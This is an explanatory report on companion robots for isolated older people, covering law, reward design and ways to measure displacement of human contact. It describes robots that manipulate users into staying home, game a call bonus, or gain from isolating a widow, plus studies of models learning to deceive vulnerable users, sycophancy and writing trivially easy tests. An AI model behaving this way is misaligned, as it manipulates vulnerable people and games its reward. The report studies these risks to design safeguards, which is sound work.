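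Efforts to limit engagement goals in AI companions have focused little on older people. When attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies in December 2025, New Jersey's Matthew Platkin named "the elderly" among those chatbots might exploit, according to Morristown Minute. But the reports that prompted the letter mostly concerned self-harm, violence, delusions and conversations with minors.

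Even if no law limited how often a companion robot spoke, consumer law could still apply to its advertising. A company that promised an older customer less loneliness without good evidence might be accused of deception. A regulator could investigate the promise by asking for the survey behind it, which is much simpler than proving that the robot made someone dependent.

### Why an engagement goal would rarely breach the EU ban

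Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a regulator has to establish all of these elements.

An engagement goal would usually not meet the legal test for harmful exploitation of vulnerable people. Many older people are not vulnerable merely because of their age, and a robot that starts a pleasant conversation does not obviously exploit them. Skipping one bingo night to talk to a robot is a change in behaviour but not significant harm. If someone became seriously depressed, the regulator would also have to separate the robot's effect from that of illness or bereavement. The Tokyo trial, which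 found no sign of displacement, would not help the regulator's case.

However, the effect is enough even if the company did not intend the harm, and the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. In a hypothetical case, a woman with early dementia owns a robot that its maker rewards for minutes of conversation. The robot learns to sound worried whenever she puts on her coat. Over a year she stops going to her day centre, eats less and becomes severely depressed. If the robot's logs showed the worried remarks becoming more frequent as her outings stopped, a regulator would have a plausible case on every part of the test.

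A relative or care worker would probably report such a case to the authorities after the harm had occurred. No authority is known to have applied the ban to a companion robot. The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious, but this duty has the same weakness as California's when the user has dementia.

### Safety standards and psychological harm

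Engineering standards are usually voluntary. ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard for personal care robots, deals mainly with physical dangers such as collisions, unstable machines and faulty batteries. It includes mental stress as a hazard but sets no limit on dependence or loss of human contact. It concentrates on robots that fetch things, carry people or support their movement, and it excludes robot toys, so a talking doll or a robotic cat might fall outside it entirely.

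The British guide BS 8611, first published in 2016, comes closer to the problem because it calls for designers to assess ethical hazards, including robot addiction and deception. An assessor could use it to ask whether a doll needs to complain when its owner goes out. But it is guidance, so a designer who ignored the question would break no law, and a buyer or assessor would find out only by asking to see the analysis. A care agency could require such an assessment in its contract.

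### Whether such rules are paternalistic

Critics can object that these rules treat competent older adults like children. No law requires broadcasters to remind a 75-year-old who watches television for six hours that she has no relationship with the presenters. If an older woman knows that her robot is a machine and prefers it to the people at her senior centre, it is hard to see why the state should interfere. Many isolated people also have less to gain from a limit than lawmakers may think, because they may spend the time away from the robot without talking to anyone.

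The objection is strongest against rules based on age alone. China's draft ban on simulated relatives would have applied equally to a retired judge and to someone with advanced dementia. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise even the final Chinese rules for defining vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose also considering mental state. This would exempt most older people from the restrictions, but someone would have to assess them. If the robot did this, it would have to monitor its owner's mental state more closely to decide how much freedom to allow her.

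The best reply is that restricting makers is different from restricting users. A user can still talk to her robot all day if the law forbids its maker to aim for dependence, and she gains control if the law requires the robot to stop when she asks. Her competence is also a weaker defence of tactics she may not notice, such as a companion app hinting that it has one more thing to say.

This reply does not justify every rule. A competent woman may want a doll that begs to come along, and a ban would deny her that. A maker could instead turn the pleading off by default and let her switch it on, much as ElliQ asks for consent before adopting a goal. A relative or care worker would have to decide for someone who cannot understand the choice, ideally after seeing whether that person still goes out when the doll asks them to stay.

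## How to limit a robot's reward for interaction

China's rules forbid developers to make dependence a goal, but they don't specify what a robot should aim for instead. If the robot learns, its developer sets that aim in the reward function. A second hour with the robot could earn no reward, for example, or a call to a friend could earn extra. These changes help, but each can fail in ways that can be shown with simple arithmetic. A robot that only follows a script needs other limits.

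### How a robot learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reviews experiments in which physical robots learned from people's reactions. The robot detects a state, such as "the user is looking away", chooses an action, such as telling a joke, and receives a number as its reward. It then adjusts its estimate of what that action is worth in that state. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it tries another at random in case it is better. A robot that learns at home tests these random actions on its owner.

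The software also counts later rewards. It maximises a total of the form R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and R₂ is the one after that. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step after that counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps after for 81%.

Developers have rewarded robots for different things. One team rewarded a robot that taught children language for a mixture of engagement and learning gains. Another team's reward for an exercise robot included a threshold of seven exercises in the first 10 minutes and allowed for fatigue. A third team trained the robot Robovie II to reduce people's discomfort, and treated the time people spent gazing at the robot as a sign of discomfort.

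An Italian system for older people treats the same gaze as a success. In *Towards Adaptation of Humanoid Robot Behaviour in Serious Game Scenarios*, Zedda, Manca and Paternò programmed the humanoid robot Pepper to run a memory game about recipes, because older people often find cognitive training tedious and drop out. After each of eight questions, the robot earns 5 points if the player is looking at it or its tablet and loses 5 if not. It earns 5 points for a broad smile and 1 for a slight smile, and loses 1 for no smile. It also earns 8 to 15 points for a right answer, depending on how it has just behaved, and loses the same amount for a wrong one.

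These weights can give the robot the same reward for a wrong answer as for a correct one. When the robot uses its most stimulating style, a correct answer adds 8 points and a wrong one subtracts 8. A player who answers wrongly while smiling and looking at the robot earns it 2 points (−8 + 5 + 5). So does a player who looks away to concentrate, doesn't smile and answers correctly (8 − 5 − 1). Zedda and colleagues trained the software on a simulated older adult and then tried it on three people aged 28 to 45. All three noticed that the robot adapted to them, but the test doesn't show whether older people would benefit.

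A penalty for ending a session gives a robot a stronger incentive to keep someone interacting. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot that prompts people with dementia to talk about their memories. The robot loses 2 points when the patient stays silent and 200 when the session ends early. A very good round earns about 7 points, so one early ending cancels the points from almost 29 such rounds. That penalty may be sensible in a short therapy session, but at home it would reward the robot for talking someone out of leaving. One safeguard outside the reward requires the software to offer a choice if the patient stays confused or upset, whatever the expected score.

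A robot can measure engagement within seconds, but a monthly loneliness questionnaire would produce only 12 scores a year, which would give little indication of which of several thousand remarks had helped. *Personalized Human-Robot Cognitive Interaction* (Munster and Jamshidnejad, 2025) calls formulating a suitable reward an open challenge. Its controller estimates a person's state of mind from their emotional responses and bases the reward on that estimate. This is closer to well-being than interaction time is, but a pleasant moment with the robot could still replace a phone call.

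### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot can do one of three things during a day with a widow. If it keeps talking, she spends 60 minutes with the robot and 20 with people, in person or by phone. If it suggests she call someone, she spends 35 minutes with the robot and 50 with people. If it stays quiet, she spends 15 minutes with the robot and 30 with people. The table scores each option under four rules, where r is minutes with the robot and h is minutes with people.

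| What the robot maximises | Keep talking | Suggest a call | Stay quiet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 60 | 35 | 15 | Keep talking |
| min(r, 30) | 30 | 30 | 15 | Tie between talking and the call |
| min(r, 30) + 0.5 × h | 40 | 55 | 30 | Suggest a call |
| r, provided that h ≥ 30 | Not allowed | 35 | 15 | Suggest a call |

A reward for robot minutes alone selects the option that leaves her with the least human company. The cap, min(r, 30), counts robot minutes only up to 30, so the robot has no reason to prolong the conversation past half an hour. She can still talk for longer, because the robot loses no reward when she does. But the cap gives the robot no reason to suggest a call, so the first two options tie.

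The contact bonus breaks the tie by adding half a point for every minute with people. At this size, it works only with the cap. Without the cap, the scores would be 70 for talking, 60 for the call and 30 for staying quiet, so the robot would keep talking. For a bonus of w points per minute with people to work alone, the call's score of 35 + 50w must exceed talking's score of 60 + 20w, so w must be more than 5/6. A developer who chooses w is deciding how many minutes with a robot are worth a minute with a friend, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

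A constraint avoids the need to weigh minutes with the robot against minutes with people. The robot may maximise its own minutes as long as the widow has at least 30 minutes with people, the amount she would have if it stayed quiet, so that it doesn't displace human company. But human contact varies from day to day. If her daughter goes on holiday, the widow may fall short of 30 minutes whatever the robot does, and a strict rule could silence it in her loneliest week. Applying the limit to her average over several weeks would be safer, but it would take longer to detect a real loss of contact.

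The baseline also has to come from the period before the robot arrived, and only a person should be able to lower it. If the developer instead recalculated it every month from her recent contact, and that contact fell to 20 minutes a day for a month, the new threshold would be 20 and the robot would be allowed to keep talking all day. Each drop in contact would lower the threshold again and allow a further drop.

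Someone who has nobody to call will have zero minutes of human contact whatever the robot does, so the bonus adds nothing and no option satisfies h ≥ 30. The cap also gives the robot no reward for offering a second half-hour of company, though she is the person most likely to welcome it. A better rule for her would require only that human contact not fall below her baseline of zero, and would raise the cap to perhaps two hours. The robot would then keep talking to her without displacing any human contact. Someone should review the setting from time to time in case she makes a friend.

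### How a robot can game a contact bonus

Minutes of human contact may be hard for a robot to measure, so a developer might count calls instead. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for every call it prompts, on top of the points for its capped minutes. Talking all day scores 30, one suggested call scores 40 and staying quiet scores 15.

The software then finds a fourth option: prompting the widow to make three one-minute calls, to her daughter, her sister and a neighbour. If she still spends at least 30 minutes with the robot, this scores 60, more than any other option. But her daughter, who has just heard that all is well, skips their usual 20-minute call in the evening. The widow's time with other people falls to 13 minutes, from the 30 she would have had on a quiet day. A report to funders would show three times as many calls as the better option produces.

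Going back to rewarding minutes would fix this problem but leave others. If the robot can time only the calls it places itself, it gets no reward for a neighbour's visit, so it might suggest a call just as the neighbour sits down. It might also ring the daughter so often that she stops answering. A developer can't anticipate every such problem, so a contact bonus is safest when it is small and someone outside the training process regularly checks whether the calls are worth having.

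### Why a far-sighted robot may gain from isolation

So far the robot has compared single days. A robot that also counts future rewards could gain by changing the user. Suppose it can make the widow more withdrawn by dwelling on icy pavements and how tiring her friends are. This annoys her and costs the robot 5 minutes of conversation today. From tomorrow she goes out less, and the robot gains 30 minutes every day. If the reward is uncapped minutes, the change in the robot's total is:

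−5 + 30γ + 30γ² + 30γ³ + … = −5 + 30γ / (1 − γ)

The change is positive when 30γ > 5(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ > 1/7, or about 0.14. A learner that weights tomorrow's reward at more than a seventh of today's will therefore score higher by isolating her. In general, losing c today to gain g on every later day raises the discounted total when γ exceeds c / (c + g).

This can happen if the software learns that certain remarks tend to precede longer conversations on later days, even if it has no concept of isolation. A robot learning from a single home would probably find this pattern very slowly, if at all, because so much else changes from week to week. A company that pools data from thousands of homes is more likely to find it.

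The threshold applies to γ per day, but developers usually set γ per exchange. Zhao and colleagues used 0.95 per round of conversation. If a robot with that setting kept learning from one day to the next, 10 rounds a day would give a daily γ of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is well above the threshold. With 50 rounds a day, it would be about 0.08, which is below the threshold. In both the published simulation and the recipe game, rewards stop counting when the session ends, so neither system can gain from what happens the next day. Letting the software learn across sessions would remove that protection, even though the change may seem harmless.

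The cap and the bonus help here too by making isolation less rewarding, though a very far-sighted learner would still gain from it. Suppose the widow spends 15 minutes a day with the robot, and withdrawal would raise this to 45. With the cap at 30, the robot gains only 15 points a day, and the threshold rises from 1/7 to 5/20, or 1/4. If withdrawal also reduces her time with people by 20 minutes a day, the bonus falls by 10 points. The daily gain is then 5, and the threshold rises to 1/2.

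Setting γ to zero is meant to remove the robot's incentive to raise its future reward, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that some training methods bring that incentive back. In one test, software could take a lower score now to make its next score higher. Software that counts only its present score should not make this trade, but some learners did. One cause was a training method that runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst with duplicates of the best. Although each copy counts only its present score, this selection favours copies that have improved their own later scores.

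A company does something similar when it A/B tests versions of a robot and keeps the one that gets more use. Over three months, it may select the version that made people withdrawn, even if both versions have γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not in a simulated news recommender. A robot maker can avoid the problem more reliably by not choosing versions based on how much people use them.

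Short-sighted software can't learn that an awkward suggestion today may lead to a friendship next month. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to keep some foresight. The software counts only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. A care worker could approve of "Would you like to ring your sister?" because she expects it to do good. Her approval would teach the robot to ask, without any reward for what the widow did afterwards. The robot would have no reason to isolate the widow unless the care worker approved of remarks that did so.

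Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three artificial settings. In one, a language model had to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass, whereas the short-sighted version wrote better programs. The method does not prevent bad behavior that takes only one step, such as a flattering reply or a plea that keeps someone in her chair for five minutes. It also fails if overseers base their approval on results, as they would if they checked usage figures before judging an action. The team does not recommend the method for today's systems, because software trained this way may miss good strategies that people don't understand. That drawback seems acceptable in a companion robot, since few families would want it to follow a long plan that a care worker couldn't explain.

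### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest early evidence that language models can learn from people's ratings to manipulate them. They trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom asked for support with a harmful wish such as taking drugs. The models learned to encourage those users because they approved of the encouragement.

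In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. New York planned to give ElliQ to 834 people, and 2% of that group would be about 17 people, too few to change an average much. A programme for isolated people may also include a higher share of susceptible users than the general public.

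The remedies worked only partly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, although the models then did better on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, a booking assistant that could no longer lie about a failed booking began to talk customers out of the trip. Because the users were simulated, the study cannot show how often real people would reward such behaviour, but it does show that a model can be harmless on average and still seriously harm a few users.

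A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and validated their doubts. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

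Ratings from robot owners may be even less informative. Akalin and Loutfi note that people who train robots tend to praise more than they criticise, and give less feedback over time. An older person who is fond of her robot may hardly criticise it.

Some developers still make engagement the main goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained successive chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase it. In seven-day trials, seven of eight new models did so, and the largest rise in engagement per active user was 19.4%. The other model had learned to produce replies that scored well on the software used to predict engagement, without engaging people more. The software rated its replies higher 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

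In response, Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. This ceiling is a sensible way to stop software from exploiting an imperfect measure, and a robot maker could copy it. But it doesn't protect users from the engagement goal itself. If more engagement harms a user, a robot that predicts engagement more accurately will harm her more. A seven-day trial is also too short to show whether her friends have stopped calling.

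Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, has come closest to actually trying a mixed reward. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things users might do next, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or returning days later. They compared ways of weighting these predictions when choosing the chatbot's replies. Most of the comparison used simulated users to continue 1,500 real conversations.

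Rewarding long messages from users, much like rewarding minutes of talk, made signs of distress 2.4 percentage points more common. Users dwelt on their troubles and wrote more. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the best mixture's gain in predicted return visits, but users disclosed less. They also appeared less distressed, probably because they said less about their problems. A mixture of 26 signals was the only weighting that increased positive feelings and appreciation without detectably changing distress or negative feelings. The company rejected a version with more predicted return visits because it made users' messages much shorter.

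This is encouraging evidence for combining several signals, but a good mixture can still fail when a model is trained harder on it. When Zhu and colleagues used the same mixture to train a model by trial and error, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content, and users disengaged more often. They deployed a more conservatively trained version, and more users came back in a live trial.

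Coming back to Ash isn't necessarily good for users. The company argues that people must return to benefit, and that engagement with Ash is associated with improvement in depression. But a person who has recovered, or found a friend to confide in, may also stop returning. None of the signals described in the study measures time with other people, so its mixture of signals has no equivalent of h in the worked example.

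### Limits that do not depend on the reward

A maker can also restrict what the robot does, regardless of what its software has learned. These limits can be applied to scripted dolls as well as learning robots, and outsiders can usually check them more easily than a reward function. Each limit has drawbacks, which are often worst for people with no one else to talk to.

A robot could start conversations only for purposes the user has chosen, such as help with walking every day or company at supper. ElliQ already asks for consent before it adopts a goal. This approach respects competent adults, including those who want a lot of conversation. But a depressed person may set no goals, and someone with dementia may forget having set them. The menu of goals should include company for its own sake, because offering only "stay in touch with family" would be cruel to someone whose family is dead.

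The robot must also let people change their minds. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot called Brian that reminded people to eat, walk, take medicine and use the bathroom. If the person said no, the robot counted its goal as unmet and kept trying. Repeating a reminder about medicine once may be justified, but repeating an invitation to chat is not. However, if the robot accepts the first refusal, some people who say no out of habit will miss a conversation they would have enjoyed.

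**Quiet hours.** During set periods, the robot answers but does not start conversations. A daily limit on the conversations it starts is also needed, because the software could otherwise start more of them during the rest of the day. If a robot starts 27 conversations over 16 hours, as ElliQ's published averages suggest, four quiet hours would remove only about seven of them.

In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 younger adults to prepare a patient's tray in a mock hospital, once with a robot that followed them and kept seeking their attention, and once with a robot that intervened selectively. Participants found the selective robot less intrusive (1.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.88 for the insistent one) and reported about the same engagement with both. However, 14 preferred the insistent robot and 15 the selective one, and some felt less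 supported and more isolated with the selective robot.

The participants averaged 31 years old and spent about five minutes on each task, so the result may not hold for an older person at home. If it does, no single schedule will suit everyone. Evenings are an obvious time for the robot to stay quiet in a busy household, but they may be the worst time for a widow who dreads them. She should be able to choose the robot's quiet hours, and it should always answer if she speaks.

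A ban on making users feel guilty for leaving would remove Hyodol's complaint that it waited all day, along with any plea made as the user leaves. This limit probably has the smallest downside, which is that some owners might feel a little less needed. A warm greeting is still worth keeping for someone who comes home to an empty flat. "Did you see anything nice?" would be kinder than "Whom did you meet?" if she has met nobody.

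Banning only replies that make users feel guilty is too narrow. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies as manipulative any pattern of replies that steers users towards prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction. That would include a chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say, which delayed people longest in the farewell experiment and involved no guilt. A better rule is that once the user says goodbye, the robot says goodbye too, unless there is a safety reason to delay, such as a pan left on the stove. The developer should also stop counting minutes towards the reward at that point. Otherwise, training will tend to produce permitted phrases that delay the user just as effectively.

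With **planned tapering**, the robot could start fewer conversations as its owner rebuilds a social life, say from 20 a day to 10 and then 5. This might prevent dependence and make it easier to return a robot that was on loan. Liang's team saw depressive symptoms rise after a loan ended. There seems to be no trial of tapering with isolated older people, so its benefit is a guess.

Tapering on a fixed timetable would do most harm to someone who has not found other company, because it would replace conversation with silence. The robot should therefore withdraw only as the user's contact with people rises, and stop withdrawing if that contact falls again. For some users it would never taper. A maker who earns a monthly subscription has little reason to offer this, so a public buyer would probably have to require it in the contract.

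When a conversation turns to loneliness or runs long, the robot can offer to connect the user to a relative or friend. This helps the user reach other people, but frequent calls wear out their patience. A daughter who gets a call every time her mother sounds sad may stop answering. The family should agree in advance how often the robot may suggest calling each person.

A user with nobody to call needs the service to provide a caller, because advice to ring a loved one would only remind her that she has none. A ten-minute weekly call takes under nine hours a year and costs about $134 at the care wage used earlier, before overheads. That is roughly a sixth of what New York planned to spend on each robot per year. Volunteers would cost less but may be hard to find and keep. If possible, the same person should call each week so that the user gets to know them.

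Before a doll goes on sale, someone with experience of isolated older people can read every line of its script and consider what it might lead a user to do. This would probably have caught Hyodol's greeting, but reviewers could not keep up with a language model's replies. If a thousand robots each have 45 exchanges a day, reading them all at ten seconds per exchange would take 125 hours a day.

Reviewers would have to read a sample of conversations, and it should include several weeks from the same home, because a single cheerful conversation looks harmless even if it is the tenth that day. This intrudes on the user's privacy, most of all for someone who tells the robot everything because she has no one else to tell, so she should be able to refuse the review without losing the robot. Reviewers also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with the flattering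 model, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it.

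## Measures that would reveal harmful over-engagement

A limit on a robot's reward or script is of little use unless someone checks whether its users still see other people. Usage logs, satisfaction surveys and loneliness scores cannot show this, because all three can look better while a person loses friends. Better measures exist, but most come from research on pets, chatbots or old age in general and need some adjustment for robots.

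### How good scores can hide harm

In an invented example, a widow scores 48 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale before her robot arrives and sees or speaks to people 20 times a month. Six months later, she talks to the robot 40 times a day, is very satisfied with it and her loneliness score has fallen to 43, but she has only 12 contacts a month with people. A programme that records only use, satisfaction and loneliness would report a success and miss the drop in human contact.

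Usage, satisfaction and loneliness scores can all improve while a user loses contact with other people. The usage log records an hour with the robot the same way whether it replaced television or time with a friend. The satisfaction survey covers only the robot. The loneliness score can improve simply because the user wants less company. That may be a relief, but if the robot breaks, the user will have fewer people to turn to than before.

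Satisfaction can stay high even when people are distressed. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) describes 13 people in Osaka, aged 83 on average, who had the small talking humanoid RoBoHoN for one to four months. Two months after the researchers took it away, participants' self-rated loneliness had risen from 1.8 to 2.8 out of 5, but their satisfaction with the relationship had barely changed, and none regretted having had the robot.

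Daily use may also be a poor guide to who is at risk. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group. The benefit did not depend on how long people had been using AI each day, but it was larger for those with older accounts. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, so the results may differ for companion robots.

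### Counting contact with people

The six questions in the Lubben Social Network Scale cover how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with at least once a month, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more), and a total below 12 out of 30 indicates isolation. The family and friends halves each have a cut-off of 6, according to *Social isolation in the oldest-old*.

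The scale was made for older adults, and *Social Isolation and Loneliness among Near-Centenarians and Centenarians* found its items reasonably consistent with one another even among people around 100 (alpha of .77). The MIT and OpenAI chatbot trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), used it to detect displacement.

This measure's weakness is that it counts the people a user is in contact with but ignores how often they talk. A daughter who used to ring every evening adds just as much to the score when she rings only once a month. Some users may also count the robot as a friend they could call on for help, which is understandable because ElliQ and Hyodol can both summon help. The interviewer should ask users to leave the robot out.

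A contact diary would reveal the daughter's missing calls. Each evening for a week or two, the user notes whom she saw or spoke to, for how long, and who initiated the contact. That last detail helps show whether she or her family is withdrawing. Zhao and colleagues used short daily surveys and found that the gap in social interactions between their groups widened over the two weeks, which a single questionnaire at the end could not have shown.

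However, diaries have no standard form or cut-off, and people with poor memories forget entries. Keeping a diary may also remind someone to ring a friend. A week of short evening phone interviews every three months would reduce the effort, though the interviewer's calls should not count as contacts.

Call and visit logs do not rely on memory. However, a phone bill does not distinguish a long talk with a sister from a long time on hold with the pharmacy, and private homes do not keep records of visitors. A robot's own log covers only the calls it places. An agency should check any log against a week's diary before relying on it, including for the oldest users, who may still use a landline. The agency also needs the user's consent, because she may not want an official to know, for example, that her son never calls.

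### Time outside the home and hours of care

A door sensor, a phone's location record or a weekly question can show how often someone goes out. This is the most direct check on a script like Hyodol's, in which the doll says it waited all day. But older people also go out less because of ice, illness or a bad hip, and someone can go out every day without speaking to anyone. The number of outings is most useful when compared with the same season a year earlier, or with similar people who have no robot. It reveals very little about people who were already housebound, and there is no accepted threshold for harm.

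*Living with AI Companions* used a related measure, time spent with other people in person, and found that heavier users of Character.AI had less of it. But the researchers asked about it only in the second survey, so they could not show that anyone's time with people had fallen. A robot programme can avoid this by taking a first measurement before it delivers the robots.

Of these measures, only hours of human care show whether the care service itself is cutting back. The agency should record both planned and delivered hours for each client, before and after the robot arrives. These are administrative records, so no questionnaire needs validating, but they can be wrong, and they don't show whether a carer stayed to talk or left as soon as the client had taken their pills.

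Staff shortages can also cut hours, so the agency should check whether hours fell further for clients with robots than for similar clients without them.

### Scales of attachment and dependence

The MIT and OpenAI trial measured emotional dependence with "craving" questions adapted from a scale about dependence on other people. The questions cover distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot, which is close to what matters with a robot. But the participants came from the general adult population, and isolated older people may answer differently.

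Other scales can mistake benefit for harm. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists statements that users rate, including "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Easing loneliness is the purpose of the robot for a person who otherwise speaks to nobody. Another statement is that the system makes socialising more engaging, so someone whose robot had given her something to talk about at bingo would score as more dependent. The statement about losing track of time is more useful, although losing track of time may not bother someone with nothing else to do.

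Scales for pet owners have been tried more with older people. The Pet Attachment Questionnaire was developed for older people and has six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pet is a friend and whether the owner talks to it. *Human-animal interaction as a social determinant of health* reported acceptable reliability (alpha of .72). But none of the questions are about being without the pet, so the questionnaire measures fondness. The Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale has 23 items, including a group called "People Replacing", according to *Walk or be walked by the dog?*. *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* adapted the scale for a study of dogs and Aibo. High scores on the "People Replacing" items don't necessarily show that a pet has displaced human contact, because someone can feel that a pet is better than people and still see her friends every week.

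Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, object to how robot researchers use the word "attachment". They cite a review in which all 30 studies relied on subjective measures. In their view, researchers should test whether people seek out the robot when distressed, whether they prefer it to an alternative, and how they react when it is unavailable, because high use is not enough to show attachment.

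Dependence tests can show how a person is attached to a robot, but not whether the attachment is harmful. One user might grieve for a broken robot and still have a full social life, while another skips her day centre out of habit and would hardly miss the robot. So a dependence score is most useful alongside a count of the user's contacts with other people. It would also help to ask what the user did the last time the robot was not working, and what she has given up since it came.

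### What family and staff notice

Relatives can miss a change that the user feels. In the Osaka study, relatives and care staff also rated how lonely they thought the participants were. Their average rose only from 2.5 to 2.8, which could easily be chance, while the participants' own ratings rose by one point. Most of the relatives visited about once a month.

Families who are withdrawing from an older relative are unreliable at reporting it. Asking a son for the dates of his last three calls to his mother is better than asking whether he keeps in touch, and interviewers can separately ask her for the same dates.

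Staff who see someone every day notice things that no scale covers. One Osaka participant, who lived in a nursing home, had often screamed and yelled before RoBoHoN came. She did so more often after it left, especially at night, and her caregiver realised only then that the robot had kept her calm. The caregiver also reported that the woman had talked more to other residents while the robot was there, but had become more aggressive towards some of them. A single score for "social behaviour" would have combined these two changes.

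### Comparing the robot with something else

When a comparison group receives nothing, as in Tokyo, researchers can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of attention. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* reports a study that compared PARO with a stuffed lion, in which both groups had extra contact with staff. If the study had not used the lion, its researchers might have credited PARO with that extra contact.

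The right comparison for a companion robot depends on the decision it will inform. Comparing the robot with a plush toy tests whether the robotics add anything, as in Moyle's trial. A small trial described in Abbott and colleagues' review compared a robotic cat with a plush toy and found no significant effect on agitation. Comparing the robot with an activity led by a person is a harder test. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists a trial that compared PARO with reading sessions, with nine people in each group. PARO increased pleasure and quality of life, but it also increased wandering.

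For people at home, a regular phone call is a useful comparison, and a human visitor is a harder one. The researchers must leave their own calls and visits out of the contact count. A weekly call adds about four contacts a month, so counting it would make the robot seem to have reduced people's contact with others. A trial testing whether the robot displaces human contact also needs a group that receives only ordinary care, because a friendly weekly caller may encourage people to get in touch with others.

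### Six months or more, including people who quit

Short studies can miss a robot displacing family contact, because families take longer than a fortnight to change their habits. Of the 30 studies in the review that Khan and Blagrove cite, 16 lasted less than a day and only five lasted two months or longer. Six months is a sensible minimum for measuring displacement, since it gives a daughter time to go from calling daily to calling weekly, but this is a judgement rather than an established limit.

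A long trial can still miss both harm and benefit. *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions* (Rebola and Malle, 2021) followed 19 people with a Joy for All pet for six months. The participants were hardly lonely or depressed at the start, and neither loneliness nor depression fell further. A larger trial with similar participants could detect them getting worse, but it could not show much benefit.

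Researchers also need to follow people who stop using the robot. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and the analysis included them. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, so a survey of only current users would have over-represented the heaviest users. However, 743 of the original 1,182 participants never answered the second survey.

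Someone may quit because she dislikes the robot, is ill or has made friends. Staff should ask why within a week or two, while she remembers. In a randomised trial, researchers should still count her in her assigned group and ask her the same questions at six months as everyone else.

People who quit by choice reveal little about how losing a robot affects those who wanted to keep it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for users of AI companions, found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. To measure the effect of an unwanted loss, researchers need to plan the robot's removal.

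### A planned period without the robot

The widow in the earlier example scored 48 for loneliness before the robot and 43 with it. If her score returns to 48 after the robot is removed, she has lost the benefit. If it rises to 53, she is lonelier than before she had the robot. This is rebound loneliness, a possible sign of dependence. If her contacts rise from 12 a month back towards 20, the robot had probably been replacing some of her contact with people. Telling these outcomes apart requires measurements from before the robot was delivered.

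The best trial of removal so far tested Kabochan, a humanoid companion robot, in seven Hong Kong care facilities. In *Effects of a Humanoid Companion Robot on Dementia Symptoms and Caregiver Distress*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 103 residents with dementia to the robot or usual care. After an eight-week baseline, the robot group had Kabochan for eight weeks, went without it for eight and then had it back for eight. Their neuropsychiatric symptoms became more severe while it was gone. The effect was small to moderate, and the groups did not differ in depression. The worsening is consistent with either the loss of a benefit or a rebound.

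The Osaka study has a similar problem. The researchers first asked about loneliness on the day they collected the robot, so the later rise in loneliness may only have returned people to their level before the trial. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers excluded three of the most relevant people, who bought their own RoBoHoN when the trial robot was due back, because they had never been without one.

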